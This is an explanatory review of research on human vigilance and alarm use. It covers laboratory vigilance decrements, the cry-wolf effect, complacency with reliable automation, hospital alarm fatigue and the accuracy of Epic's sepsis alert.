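People also miss signals because they have stopped looking. A watcher who is daydreaming or briefly asleep produces no hits or false alarms, and in the data this can look like a stricter threshold, a loss of sensitivity, or both.

Researchers can identify lapses by varying the strength of the signal. An attentive watcher rarely misses an obvious signal, so such a miss suggests a lapse. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method in 2021 and found that, over time, watchers' sensitivity fell, their threshold became stricter and they lapsed more often. Another team applied the method to a large existing set of results and found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

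In these studies, detections seem to fall mostly because watchers adopt stricter thresholds for reporting a signal. Lapses also seem to contribute, while sensitivity seems to decline mainly in fast, demanding tasks. In a control room, knowing which of these caused a miss matters mainly for preventing further misses.

### Judging numbers and symbols

Most vigilance experiments ask people to notice a physical difference, such as a brighter light or a longer line, but many real watchers have to judge what numbers or words mean. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley describe the results for such tasks as "wildly inconsistent" in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. In experiments from 1984, people looked at pairs of digits. When the signal was a pair differing by no more than one, detections fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between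 4 and 14, detections gradually rose. A later team could not reproduce the rise, and other studies have found the usual decline or little change.

The tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Anyone with time to read two clear digits can tell whether they differ by one, so errors are probably slips or guesses, and the usual calculation of sensitivity doesn't suit them. In other experiments, the researchers blurred the digits or surrounded the letters with distractors, so they may have tested eyesight rather than judgement.

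Gyles and colleagues designed a task to avoid both problems. They asked people to imagine protecting a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, a new display showed four three-digit numbers, and the watcher had to judge whether they came from normal activity or an attack. Numbers from normal activity averaged 490, and those from an attack averaged 510. Individual numbers varied widely around both averages, so the watcher had to estimate the average of all four. One display in five showed an attack.

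Among the 180 people analyzed, the hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, with an uncertainty range from a 2.5-point fall to a slight rise. Lapses increased from about 5 percent of displays to 7 percent, but people also became a little better at estimating the averages, which partly offset the increase in lapses.

The task lasted only 12 minutes, and an attack every 7.5 seconds is not rare. However, the same laboratory had found a clear decline in performance on tasks of physical perception with the same proportion of signals, and earlier work had found that such a decline could appear within 12 minutes. The result is a reason not to assume that someone reading figures will decline as fast as someone watching a pointer, but it is weak evidence about how someone would perform when reading figures all afternoon.

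### Missing rare targets without a long watch

Making targets rarer also causes people to miss a larger share of them, even when they can examine each picture for as long as they like. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect (prevalence is another word for base rate). Unlike the vigilance decrement, it does not depend on how long someone has been watching.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-ray images of baggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. They gave up the search sooner when they seldom found a tool, although the tools were no harder to see.

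An older experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun (1969) suggests that how often a signal appears changes people's threshold for reporting it. People saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger than the others. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2 to 36 percent. When larger disks were common, people had more hits and more false alarms.

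People may miss some rare targets because, after answering "no" to dozens of pictures in a row, they press the same key again an instant before recognising the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) gave people a key for correcting their previous answer, and most of the extra misses associated with rare targets disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) tried the same remedy with more difficult pictures, closer to real baggage images, and many misses remained. A correction key is easy to provide and worth having, but it can't help someone who ended the search before reaching the target.

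### From the laboratory to work

Watching a pointer on a blank dial is not much like driving on a motorway or working in a control room. In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) checked 39 driving tasks from published experiments on drivers' vigilance for 18 features of classic vigilance tasks. These features included an isolated watcher, infrequent signals at unpredictable times and a long, monotonous session. On average, the driving tasks had 36 percent of the features, and the closest match had 12 of the 18.

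The comparison is less damaging than the 36 percent match suggests, because only about 18 percent of the features clearly conflicted. For the other 46 percent, the published descriptions did not contain enough detail to decide. Only about a fifth of the driving tasks had a stated signal rate. Cabrall and colleagues therefore showed that nobody should apply Mackworth's half-hour to driving without further evidence, but they did not show that drivers stay alert.

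Peter Hancock made a more radical objection in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013). He argued that the decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters and display designers make people stare at something dull they did not choose, then treat their falling performance as a defect of human attention. If he is right, designers should change the task before replacing the watcher.

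Changing the task affects how well people keep watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by J. A. Adams and others in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they still missed some signals. In another study, people who practised for hundreds of trials until detection became automatic also kept up their performance. Teichner (1972) reviewed 37 studies with simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people could detect the signals to begin with. But more complexity doesn't always help. When Harry Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal.

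The wartime radar crews are a problem for Hancock's argument, because their performance fell before any psychologist designed a task for them. He could answer that a radar screen is also a badly designed task. Lifeguards are harder to explain this way, because nobody designed the swimming pool as a display. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, by Sharpe and Tyndall, cites studies Sharpe worked on in which lifeguards became markedly worse at detecting drowning within ten minutes, whatever their experience.

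Sharpe and Tyndall conclude from this and from research on the brain that perfect vigilance is impossible. That is probably true, but an employer doesn't need perfection. It is more useful to compare how often the watcher and the available alternatives miss abnormalities, which we can't learn by measuring brain rhythms.

People can also become slower to notice signals without missing many of them. In a two-hour experiment by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic control display for 10 signals per half-hour. They took significantly longer to notice the signals as the session went on. A few extra seconds may be harmless when an abnormality develops slowly, such as a tank gradually filling, but serious when it develops quickly, such as two aircraft converging.

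### Keeping watchers effective

Mackworth's result with the rest break supports changing watchers regularly, but shorter pauses may be enough. H. M. Jenkins (1958) had people watch a version of the clock while also responding to flashes of light. When they worked without interruptions, they detected fewer double jumps and responded more slowly to the lights as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

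A colleague would still have to cover the pauses, because at that rate about a tenth of all brief signals would occur during them, roughly the share lost to the decrement in Mackworth's test. Breaks also do not reduce the misses of a fresh watcher, but other measures may. According to See, pairs of people detect more signals than one person alone, and detections rise when the rewards and penalties favour reporting.

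Feedback helps too, but it is hard to give in real work. A supervisor can tell a watcher about a missed signal only if somebody else knows the signal was there, and in most workplaces nobody knows until the damage appears.

#### Inserted test targets

Airports work around this difficulty in baggage screening with software that occasionally adds a weapon's image to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the weapon was a test. This gives the screener feedback, makes targets less rare, and lets the employer measure the hit rate for the inserted images.

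Laboratory results give some reason to expect that exposing watchers to frequent signals will help them detect rare ones. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a larger share of signals when there are more of them, and that people who train with frequent signals do better even when signals later become scarce. In a follow-up to their baggage experiment, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses during the long stretches between bursts, when targets were rare.

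However, the insertion rate limits the benefit. If the software added a weapon to 2 percent of bags and screeners behaved like the people in the 2005 experiment, they would still miss between 16 and 30 percent of the targets, because 2 percent lies between the two lower rates tested there. Reducing the miss rate to 7 percent would require a target in every second bag, which would leave screeners little time for passengers. Screeners may also get better at finding the kinds of weapon in the software's library without getting better at noticing unfamiliar ones.

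Bainbridge objected to artificial signals because operators would stop trusting a computer that faked its own failures. This objection applies less strongly to baggage screening, because the test image shows a fake weapon rather than a fake fault in the scanner, and the screener learns within seconds whether the weapon was real. But if real weapons turned up in one bag in a million, there would be 20,000 test images for every real weapon, and a screener could reasonably assume that any weapon on the screen was a test. Testing therefore works only if screeners have to respond before they know whether a weapon is real, and if responding takes little time or effort.

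In a chemical plant, the objection is much stronger. A false reading on a live instrument could lead the operator to open a valve that should stay shut, and an operator who has learned that some readings are fake may hesitate over a real one. Plants can instead stage faults in a simulator, which gives operators practice but doesn't increase the number of events they see on the instruments in the real control room.

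### How much half an hour matters

Bainbridge's half-hour is an odd limit. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline in watchers' performance is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens within the first 15. An employer who changes watchers every 30 minutes because of Mackworth's experiment therefore replaces them at about the time when most of the decline has already happened.

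People in the three laboratories' experiments were still detecting between half and three-quarters of the signals at the end of the session. Watchers in such experiments usually give very few false alarms, so an engineer would be pleased with an intrusion detector that performed as well. The experiments support only the claim that most people cannot maintain their initial performance on a dull visual task without a break, and that their initial performance is often not very good.

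The weaker claim may overestimate how well people watch for the events that worried Bainbridge. Mackworth's signals came every two minutes or so, and his watchers knew that more would come. See describes sentries who stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting a significant signal. The low-prevalence effect suggests that such sentries would do worse than people in a laboratory, but this is hard to test. If an abnormality occurs once a year, it takes twenty years to observe how watchers respond to twenty of them, and a researcher who stages more makes the event less rare.

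## Experiments on people working with imperfect alarms

An alarm relieves people of watching, but they still have to decide how much to trust it. Researchers study this by giving people an alarm that makes a known number of mistakes, usually while they are busy with other tasks. They record which alarms people act on and which failures people notice without the alarm's help.

### The cry-wolf effect

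People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond to the next alarm slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it with threats of electric shock in *Cry Wolf* (1984).

In one version, people received three successive warnings during the three minutes before a shock was due, and could protect themselves at any point. If the shock never came, the warnings were a false alarm. Breznitz wanted to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour. Most people who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so in the next experiment he used the instructions to control how long they had to decide. The distinction between fear and action is also useful outside the laboratory, because a responder who feels no fear after fifty false alarms but still checks the pump is doing the job well.

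Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10 percent responded to all the alarms or to none.

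Some alarms looked and sounded more urgent than others, with a red light instead of green and a more insistent cockpit sound. Bliss (1993) reports in his dissertation on the same research, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the other task changed response rates only modestly.

The effect may also begin fairly abruptly. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39 percent of warnings were true, but slowly when only 25 percent were. For many alarms in actual use, the share is far lower, because false alarms outnumber true ones when abnormalities are rare.

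### Probability matching

Probability matching also occurs outside work with alarms. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe a general tendency to divide repeated choices among options in proportion to each option's chance of producing a reward, even though this reduces the total reward.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor way to deal with alarms. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and the responder cannot tell which, someone who matches will respond to 25 alarms, in effect picked at random, and about six of those will be true. The table compares this with responding to every alarm and with ignoring every alarm, counting each needless response as one unit of loss.

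| What the responder does | True alarms acted on | Needless responses | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to all 100 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Responds to 25 at random | about 6 | about 19 | about 38 | about 394 |
| Ignores all 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 500 |

Matching is never the best strategy, because every alarm involves the same choice at the same odds. If responding to one is worthwhile, so is responding to all of them. With these numbers, responding to every alarm is best if a miss is more than three times as bad as a needless response. Below that ratio, ignoring every alarm is best. When a miss is 20 times as bad, the expected loss from matching is about five times that from always responding.

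There are reasons to answer only some alarms, but they don't justify matching the share of responses to the share of true alarms. A responder may have time to answer only 25 alarms out of 100. Someone who ignores every alarm will never find out that a technician has fixed the detector, so it makes sense to check a few.

#### Averages that hide individuals

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found much less matching than Bliss and colleagues had. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students worked in a simulated chemical plant. A red light indicated that a container of the product was faulty, and the student, who also had to order chemicals, decided whether to send the container for rework. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. The researchers varied the number of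 faulty containers so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true, and told each student the figures.

When no more than half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all, although the average response rates looked like matching. When 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all. Bliss later reviewed several of his own experiments and, according to Manzey and colleagues, found that up to 52 percent of people took an all-or-none approach when they couldn't check the alarms. The share of people who match evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

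Students in the plant experiment gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, whether the mistake was a miss or a needless rework. Ignoring alarms that were mostly false therefore earned the most points, and it left more time for ordering chemicals, which also earned points. The 16 students who ignored nearly every alarm were doing what the scoring rewarded. This makes the cry-wolf effect look less like a weakness of character, but it is still a concern where a miss could kill someone, because responders may act on the consequences for themselves rather than for other people.

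Manzey and colleagues drew two conclusions about alarms that a responder cannot check. If most alarms are true, people will act on nearly all of them anyway, so a machine might as well respond instead. If most are false but a miss would be disastrous, the employer should order people to respond to every alarm, as airlines do with the cockpit system that warns of a collision with another aircraft. The first conclusion needs some caution because, if 40 percent of alarms are false, 40 percent of a machine's automatic stops would be unnecessary. Only a process that can be stopped with little disruption can tolerate that.

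### Compliance and reliance

People can trust an alarm by complying with it, as when a driver brakes because a collision warning sounds, or by relying on it, as when the driver looks down at the radio because the warning is silent. Joachim Meyer, who drew this distinction in papers from 2001 and 2004, predicted that false alarms would mainly reduce compliance and misses would mainly reduce reliance. After many false alarms, the driver would brake late. After a few missed hazards, the driver would keep watching the road even when the warning is silent, which is safer but means the device saves no effort.

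If Meyer is right, lowering an alarm's threshold will make people believe the alarm less when it sounds but trust its silence more.

Experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) suggest that the trade may be worse than this, because false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance. One possible reason is that people judge the device as a whole, so a responder who has seen thirty false alarms also doubts the device when it is silent. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, because a responder who investigates a false alarm learns at once that it was false but may never learn about a miss. A designer who lowered the threshold to prevent misses could then end up with responders who ignore more alarms and also spend more time checking when the device is silent.

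Manzey and colleagues found no sign of this. In their first experiment, everyone left the containers alone when the light was green in the three conditions where a green light was correct at least 86 percent of the time, even though 50 to 90 percent of the alarms in those conditions were false. However, making faults rarer raised the share of false alarms but also made the green light more reliable, which could have offset any doubts the false alarms caused about it. They acknowledged that they had not designed the experiments to detect such effects, and they listed earlier studies on both sides.

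False alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, as Meyer predicted, but there is less support for the claim that these effects are independent. Designers therefore can't safely assume that false alarms don't affect reliance.

### Whether a poor alarm is worse than none

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) combined the results of 22 studies to find out how reliable an automatic aid must be to help. The more reliable the aid, the better the person and the aid performed together. Below a reliability of about 70 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 65 to 75 percent), the pair did worse than a person with no aid.

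An aid can make people perform worse because compensating for its mistakes takes effort. In an experiment by Wickens and others (2005), people controlled a simulated drone while an alarm monitored one of their tasks. When the alarm caught only 60 percent of the problems, people looked at that task more than people without an alarm did, but they did worse at it and had less attention left for their other tasks.

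Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested alarms above and below the 70 percent line. They divided 65 engineering students into five groups for a simplified flight simulation. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four engine gauges for any pointer that left its normal range. Sixteen engine failures occurred in each of three ten-minute blocks. One group had no alarm. The other four had alarms that never went off falsely and detected 68.75, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 percent of the failures, depending on the group.

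Every group with an alarm did better than the group without one. Students without an alarm detected 73 percent of the failures. Student and alarm together detected 91 percent with the worst alarm and 96 percent with the best. The differences among the four alarm groups were too small to be statistically reliable.

Eye tracking showed that students with the worst alarm spent more and more time looking at the gauges as the session went on, until they were looking about as much as students with no alarm. They began with the best scores on the cursor task but got slightly worse while the other groups improved, so all five groups finished about level.

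Onnasch and colleagues took this as further support for a limit near 70 percent, below which they thought an alarm was no longer helpful. That seems too harsh, because students with the worst alarm, together with the alarm itself, detected 17 percentage points more of the failures than students without one. They also looked at the gauges about as much and did no worse at the other tasks.

The experiment doesn't refute the estimate by Wickens and Dixon either. Its worst alarm, at 68.75 percent, is within their confidence interval, and the alarm that did harm in the 2005 experiment was well below it. Their synthesis also included aids that gave false alarms, while the flight simulation had none. A responder can make up for misses by checking the gauges, but false alarms interrupt the other tasks and may discourage people from acting on true ones.

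The 70 percent estimate is best read as a warning that a sufficiently bad alarm can do harm, not as a general standard for alarms in service. It comes from experiments in which failures were common. Reliability in the flight simulation meant the hit rate, while some of the other studies also counted false alarms against it.

### Complacency

When an alarm has caught every failure so far, checking the gauges seems a waste of time, so people check them less often and are slower to notice a failure the alarm misses. Researchers call this complacency.

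Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand for three sessions of about 100 minutes each while an automatic system watched the other displays for failures. The system was 87, 98 or 99.7 percent reliable. According to Onnasch and colleagues, people caught fewer of the system's misses, and took longer to catch them, as its reliability increased. People did no better in the later sessions. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), who studied monitoring for a single failure, had also found that people working with a highly reliable system were worse at detecting what it missed.

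In other experiments, people adjusted their checks to the system's reliability almost perfectly. The students in the flight simulation also seem to have adjusted somewhat. If they dealt with every failure that set off the alarm, subtracting those failures from the total gives the share of the alarm's misses that they caught by themselves.

| Hit rate of the alarm | Failures detected by student and alarm together | Share of the alarm's misses that students caught (calculated) |
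|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73% | – |
| 68.75% | 91% | 70% |
| 75% | 92% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 93% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 96% | 33% |

Students with the two worst alarms caught the failures their alarm missed almost as often as students with no alarm caught failures. Students with the best alarm caught only a third of the failures it missed, but this figure is rough because that alarm missed just three failures per student.

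Whether this is a fault depends on what else the students could have been doing. The best alarm missed only one failure in a ten-minute block, and somebody who stares at the gauges throughout to catch it will neglect the cursor and the fuel. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should judge people first by how they divide their attention, not only by the failures they detect. Even someone who checked the gauges exactly as often as they should would miss some failures.

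The total number of detected failures can also rise while people get worse at catching the ones the alarm misses. Suppose an alarm catches 87 percent of failures and its user catches 70 percent of the rest, so together they catch 96 percent. An alarm that catches 99.7 percent detects more failures even if its user catches none of the rest.

This argument no longer holds once the alarm has failed silently. Its user is then likely to do worse the better the alarm was before. A periodic test or a heartbeat signal is more promising than telling people to stay alert, because Bailey and Scerbo's participants didn't learn to check more even over several hours.

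When people do notice that an alarm has failed, they may trust it too little. Onnasch and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single failure damaged people's trust in an automatic system and changed how they used it. In their own experiment, students underestimated the reliability of the two best alarms, rating one at 80 percent when it was 87.5 percent reliable and the other at 87 percent when it was 93.75 percent reliable.

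### Giving the responder more information

Researchers have tried three ways of giving responders more or better-chosen information than a simple alarm does, so that they need to guess less.

#### Graded alarms

Robert Sorkin and others proposed likelihood alarms in 1988. These alarms have several signals instead of one, each indicating how likely the danger is.

This could help, for example, with the detector that has 100 abnormalities in a million cases. With its threshold at L = 10, it gives 97 true alarms and about 2,400 false ones, and they all sound the same. It could instead show a red light when L is above 9,999 and an amber light when L is between 10 and 9,999. It would then give 72 red alarms, 64 of them true, and about 2,400 amber ones, 33 of them true. The responder could hurry more for red alarms than for amber ones.

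The detector is no more sensitive than before, but it now distinguishes strong scores from weak ones. The danger is that responders will learn to ignore amber lights, since only about 1 percent of them are true alarms, and so miss the third of abnormalities that those lights signal.

Manzey and colleagues report that likelihood alarms, which grade how likely a problem is, significantly improved people's decisions in experiments where they had no other information. The grades probably matter less when people can look at the data themselves.

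#### Access to the raw data

Manzey and colleagues repeated their chemical plant experiment with 80 new students, who could now check a container before deciding what to do. The check always gave the right answer, but it took about eight seconds, during which the students could not order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90 percent of the alarms were false, students checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored nine alarms in ten. As a result, they made the right decision on about 98 percent of alarms when only one in ten was true, but on 87 percent when nine in ten were true, because they then often sent containers for rework without checking.

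A student who ignored an alarm that was 10 percent likely to be true took the same risk of being wrong as one who obeyed an alarm that was 90 percent likely to be true, and lost the same number of points for a mistake. Yet students accepted the risk of a needless rework but not the risk of a miss. They may have been thinking about a real chemical plant rather than the points, or found it more comfortable to obey an alarm than to ignore it.

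The students also checked some of the green lights. When the share of green lights that were correct fell from 98 to 93 percent, the share they checked rose from almost none to about 40 percent. A few misses can evidently make people rely on an alarm much less.

Checking took time. In the three conditions where at most half the alarms were true, students placed about 61 orders for chemicals, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks. Two further experiments, with 60 students each, tested how much trouble people would put up with to check. Making each check take about 14 seconds hardly changed the pattern, but adding a third task did. When one alarm in ten was true, three of the 12 students now ignored more than nine alarms in ten. In the condition where 93 percent of green lights were correct, students checked about 9 percent of them instead of 40 percent.

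Access to the raw data strongly reduces the cry-wolf effect if responders have time to use the data and the data don't come from the same faulty sensor as the alarm.

#### Alert wording

A spoken or written alert can describe a problem and its location, but a long alert takes time to hear or read. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether an assistant could save time by leaving out what the listener already knew. Each of the 114 participants supervised four simulated drones on a screen of 24 changing numbers and had to click any number that became critical. Three or four problems arose in each 17-second scene. Before the scene, a briefing told participants about either most of these problems or only a few.

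One group had an assistant that announced every problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep. The other group's assistant used a model of what the listener knew to shorten its announcements. For example, if the briefing had mentioned that drone 3's battery would fail, the assistant might say only "battery low". It used the time saved to announce other problems.

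Participants caught 85.8 percent of the problems with the second assistant and 78.5 percent with the first. Nearly all the benefit came in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems, where participants caught 86.0 percent with the second assistant and 74.5 percent with the first. When the briefing had covered most of the problems, the difference was too small to be reliable.

People understood the short alerts well. After a short alert, their first click was on a correct number 93 percent of the time, whereas the words alone would have led them to a correct number only 29 percent of the time. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to find the right number after a short alert ended, but the alert was more than a second shorter, so they still found the number about half a second sooner.

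The improvement cannot be credited to the shorter wording alone, because the second assistant also chose different problems to announce. It alerted people to 94 percent of the problems missing from their briefings, compared with 38 percent for the first. The first assistant had used up its speaking time before the latest problems arose and announced none of them, while the second announced 83 percent. Das and colleagues accept that their experiment tests the whole policy and cannot isolate the effect of shorter wording. An assistant that spoke in full but announced the unexpected problems first would have made a fairer comparison.

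The second assistant also had the full contents of each briefing. A real assistant would have to estimate what the responder knew, and "battery low" is a poor alert for a responder who has forgotten which drone it refers to. Both assistants' alerts were always accurate, so the experiment did not test whether better wording can restore trust after false alarms.

### Failures every few minutes

In all these experiments, abnormalities were far more common than in most real monitoring. The flight simulation had an engine failure about every 37 seconds. In the chemical plant, even when faults were rarest, about one container in 19 was faulty, or roughly one every three minutes.

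Frequent failures let people learn quickly how reliable an alarm is. Students in the flight simulation were told only that their alarm was imperfect, yet after 20 minutes those with the two worst alarms estimated its reliability to within three percentage points on average. A responder who has heard 200 false alarms and no true one cannot judge the alarm this accurately, because that record is consistent with an alarm that is true once in 100 times and with one that is true once in 10,000 times. The responder might reasonably treat those two alarms very differently.

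The sessions were also short. Onnasch and colleagues thought their 30-minute sessions might have understated the harm from a poor alarm, because students who kept up their performance by working harder might not be able to do so all day. Even Bailey and Scerbo's three long sessions totaled less than one working day.

The effect of the low stakes is harder to judge. A missed engine failure corrected itself after ten seconds and had no consequences, and the students in the chemical plant experiment worked for a bonus of a few euros. People responsible for real aircraft or patients may be much less willing to ignore an alarm, and one study of air traffic controllers found no cry-wolf effect. But each false alarm also interrupts their real work, and in the chemical plant experiment, extra work brought the cry-wolf effect back.

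## Alarms in daily use: hospitals, control rooms and security teams

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to study whatever alarms occur, and they often can't count the missed abnormalities. But they can observe responders doing their jobs with real patients and industrial plants, long after the alarms have stopped being new to them.

### A month of alarms in intensive care

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the 77 adult intensive-care beds of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The bedside monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 also made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two of those beds would hear one about every four minutes.

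Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms of six kinds, all for potentially dangerous heart rhythms. They looked at seven ECG leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and at blood pressure and oxygen readings when needed. They counted an alarm as false if, for example, the monitor had signalled a stopped heart but one lead still showed regular beats. They judged 88.8 percent of the alarms to be false. When pairs of the nurses rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 percent.

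In one false alarm, six leads showed what looked like a lethal rhythm, probably because the patient was brushing their teeth. The seventh lead showed a normal heartbeat, but it was not one of the two on the bedside screen, so a glance at the screen would not have shown that the alarm was false.

A single patient, whose heart signals were weak in most leads, produced 45 percent of the checked alarms. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, the overall false-alarm rate of 88.8 percent means that about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

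Many of the true alarms called for no action. The nurses confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Of these, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died. More than 99 percent of that month's tachycardia alarms did not call for treatment, but someone who ignored them all would have missed six patients whose lives were in danger.

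Some of the alarms came from settings that nobody had changed. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate of about 130 to 135, while the hospital's default limit was 130. The monitor gave 15,296 alarms for the rhythm and 15,433 for the rate, and averaged 211 alarms of all kinds an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit, but Drew and colleagues thought it unreasonable to rely on busy people to remember this, and wanted the monitor to suggest a new limit automatically.

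The study has no miss rate, because the nurses checked only alarms that the monitors gave. When the ECG signal stays too noisy for too long, however, the monitor stops checking for abnormal rhythms and sounds a continuous foghorn tone to warn staff that it would miss them. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail this obviously, but staff on these wards had to pick out the tone from all the other sounds.

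### How quickly nurses respond

Alarm fatigue, as hospital staff call it, is much the same as the cry-wolf effect, except that true but unimportant alarms can also cause it. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for it in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015) by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 percent in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward were non-actionable.

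The researchers timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm sounded while no clinician was with the patient. They grouped these alarms by the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient's equipment in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
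|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response was ten times slower after 80 alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median changed little and was shortest in the group with the most preceding alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. The groups with the most preceding alarms were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the difference between them and the middle groups could have been due to chance.

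Several things besides fatigue would produce a table like this. A baby who has kicked a sensor loose dozens of times in two hours, and been fine each time, is probably fine the next time, so a nurse who finishes another task first may have judged correctly how rarely that baby's alarms signal a real problem. Sicker patients may also set off more alarms and make more work, so the nurse may be slow because she is busy. Slow responses may also cause more alarms, since a loose sensor keeps setting them off until somebody reattaches it.

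Bonafide and colleagues compared each nurse's responses with one another, so the result doesn't merely reflect slower nurses having patients whose alarms sounded more often. But they acknowledged that they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or illness. Separating the effect of fatigue from those factors would take an experiment in which a hospital randomly assigned similar patients to alarm settings that produced more or fewer alarms.

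A larger study by some of the same researchers had results more favorable to the nurses. It covered 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* Nurses took seven minutes on average to respond, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They were slower when a family member was at the bedside, which makes sense if a parent can call for help. They also got a little slower with each hour of the shift, which alarm fatigue could explain, but so could ordinary tiredness.

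The under-a-minute figure is reassuring, since a nurse who answers 99 useless alarms slowly but the one actionable alarm quickly is doing well. Nurses seem to manage this partly by knowing the patient. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), an observational study, also found that nurses used clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond. But actionable alarms are so rare on a ward that any average response time for them is based on few events, and one very late response to a dying child matters more than the average.

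### An AI alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the record and alerts staff when the risk crosses a threshold. Researchers can count this alarm's misses, because patients who develop sepsis appear in the records whether or not an alert went out.

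In 2021, researchers in Michigan published a test of the first version on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 (67 percent). It still gave alerts for 18 percent of all patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient with an alert had a 12 percent chance of having sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

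Other hospitals got very different results from the same version. Detectors are often judged by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the area ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

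Results also depend on what counts as a hit. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments. When an alert at any time during a visit counted, the model detected 41 percent of sepsis cases, and 31 percent of its alerts were correct. Within a six-hour window, it detected 15 percent of cases, and fewer than 8 percent of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

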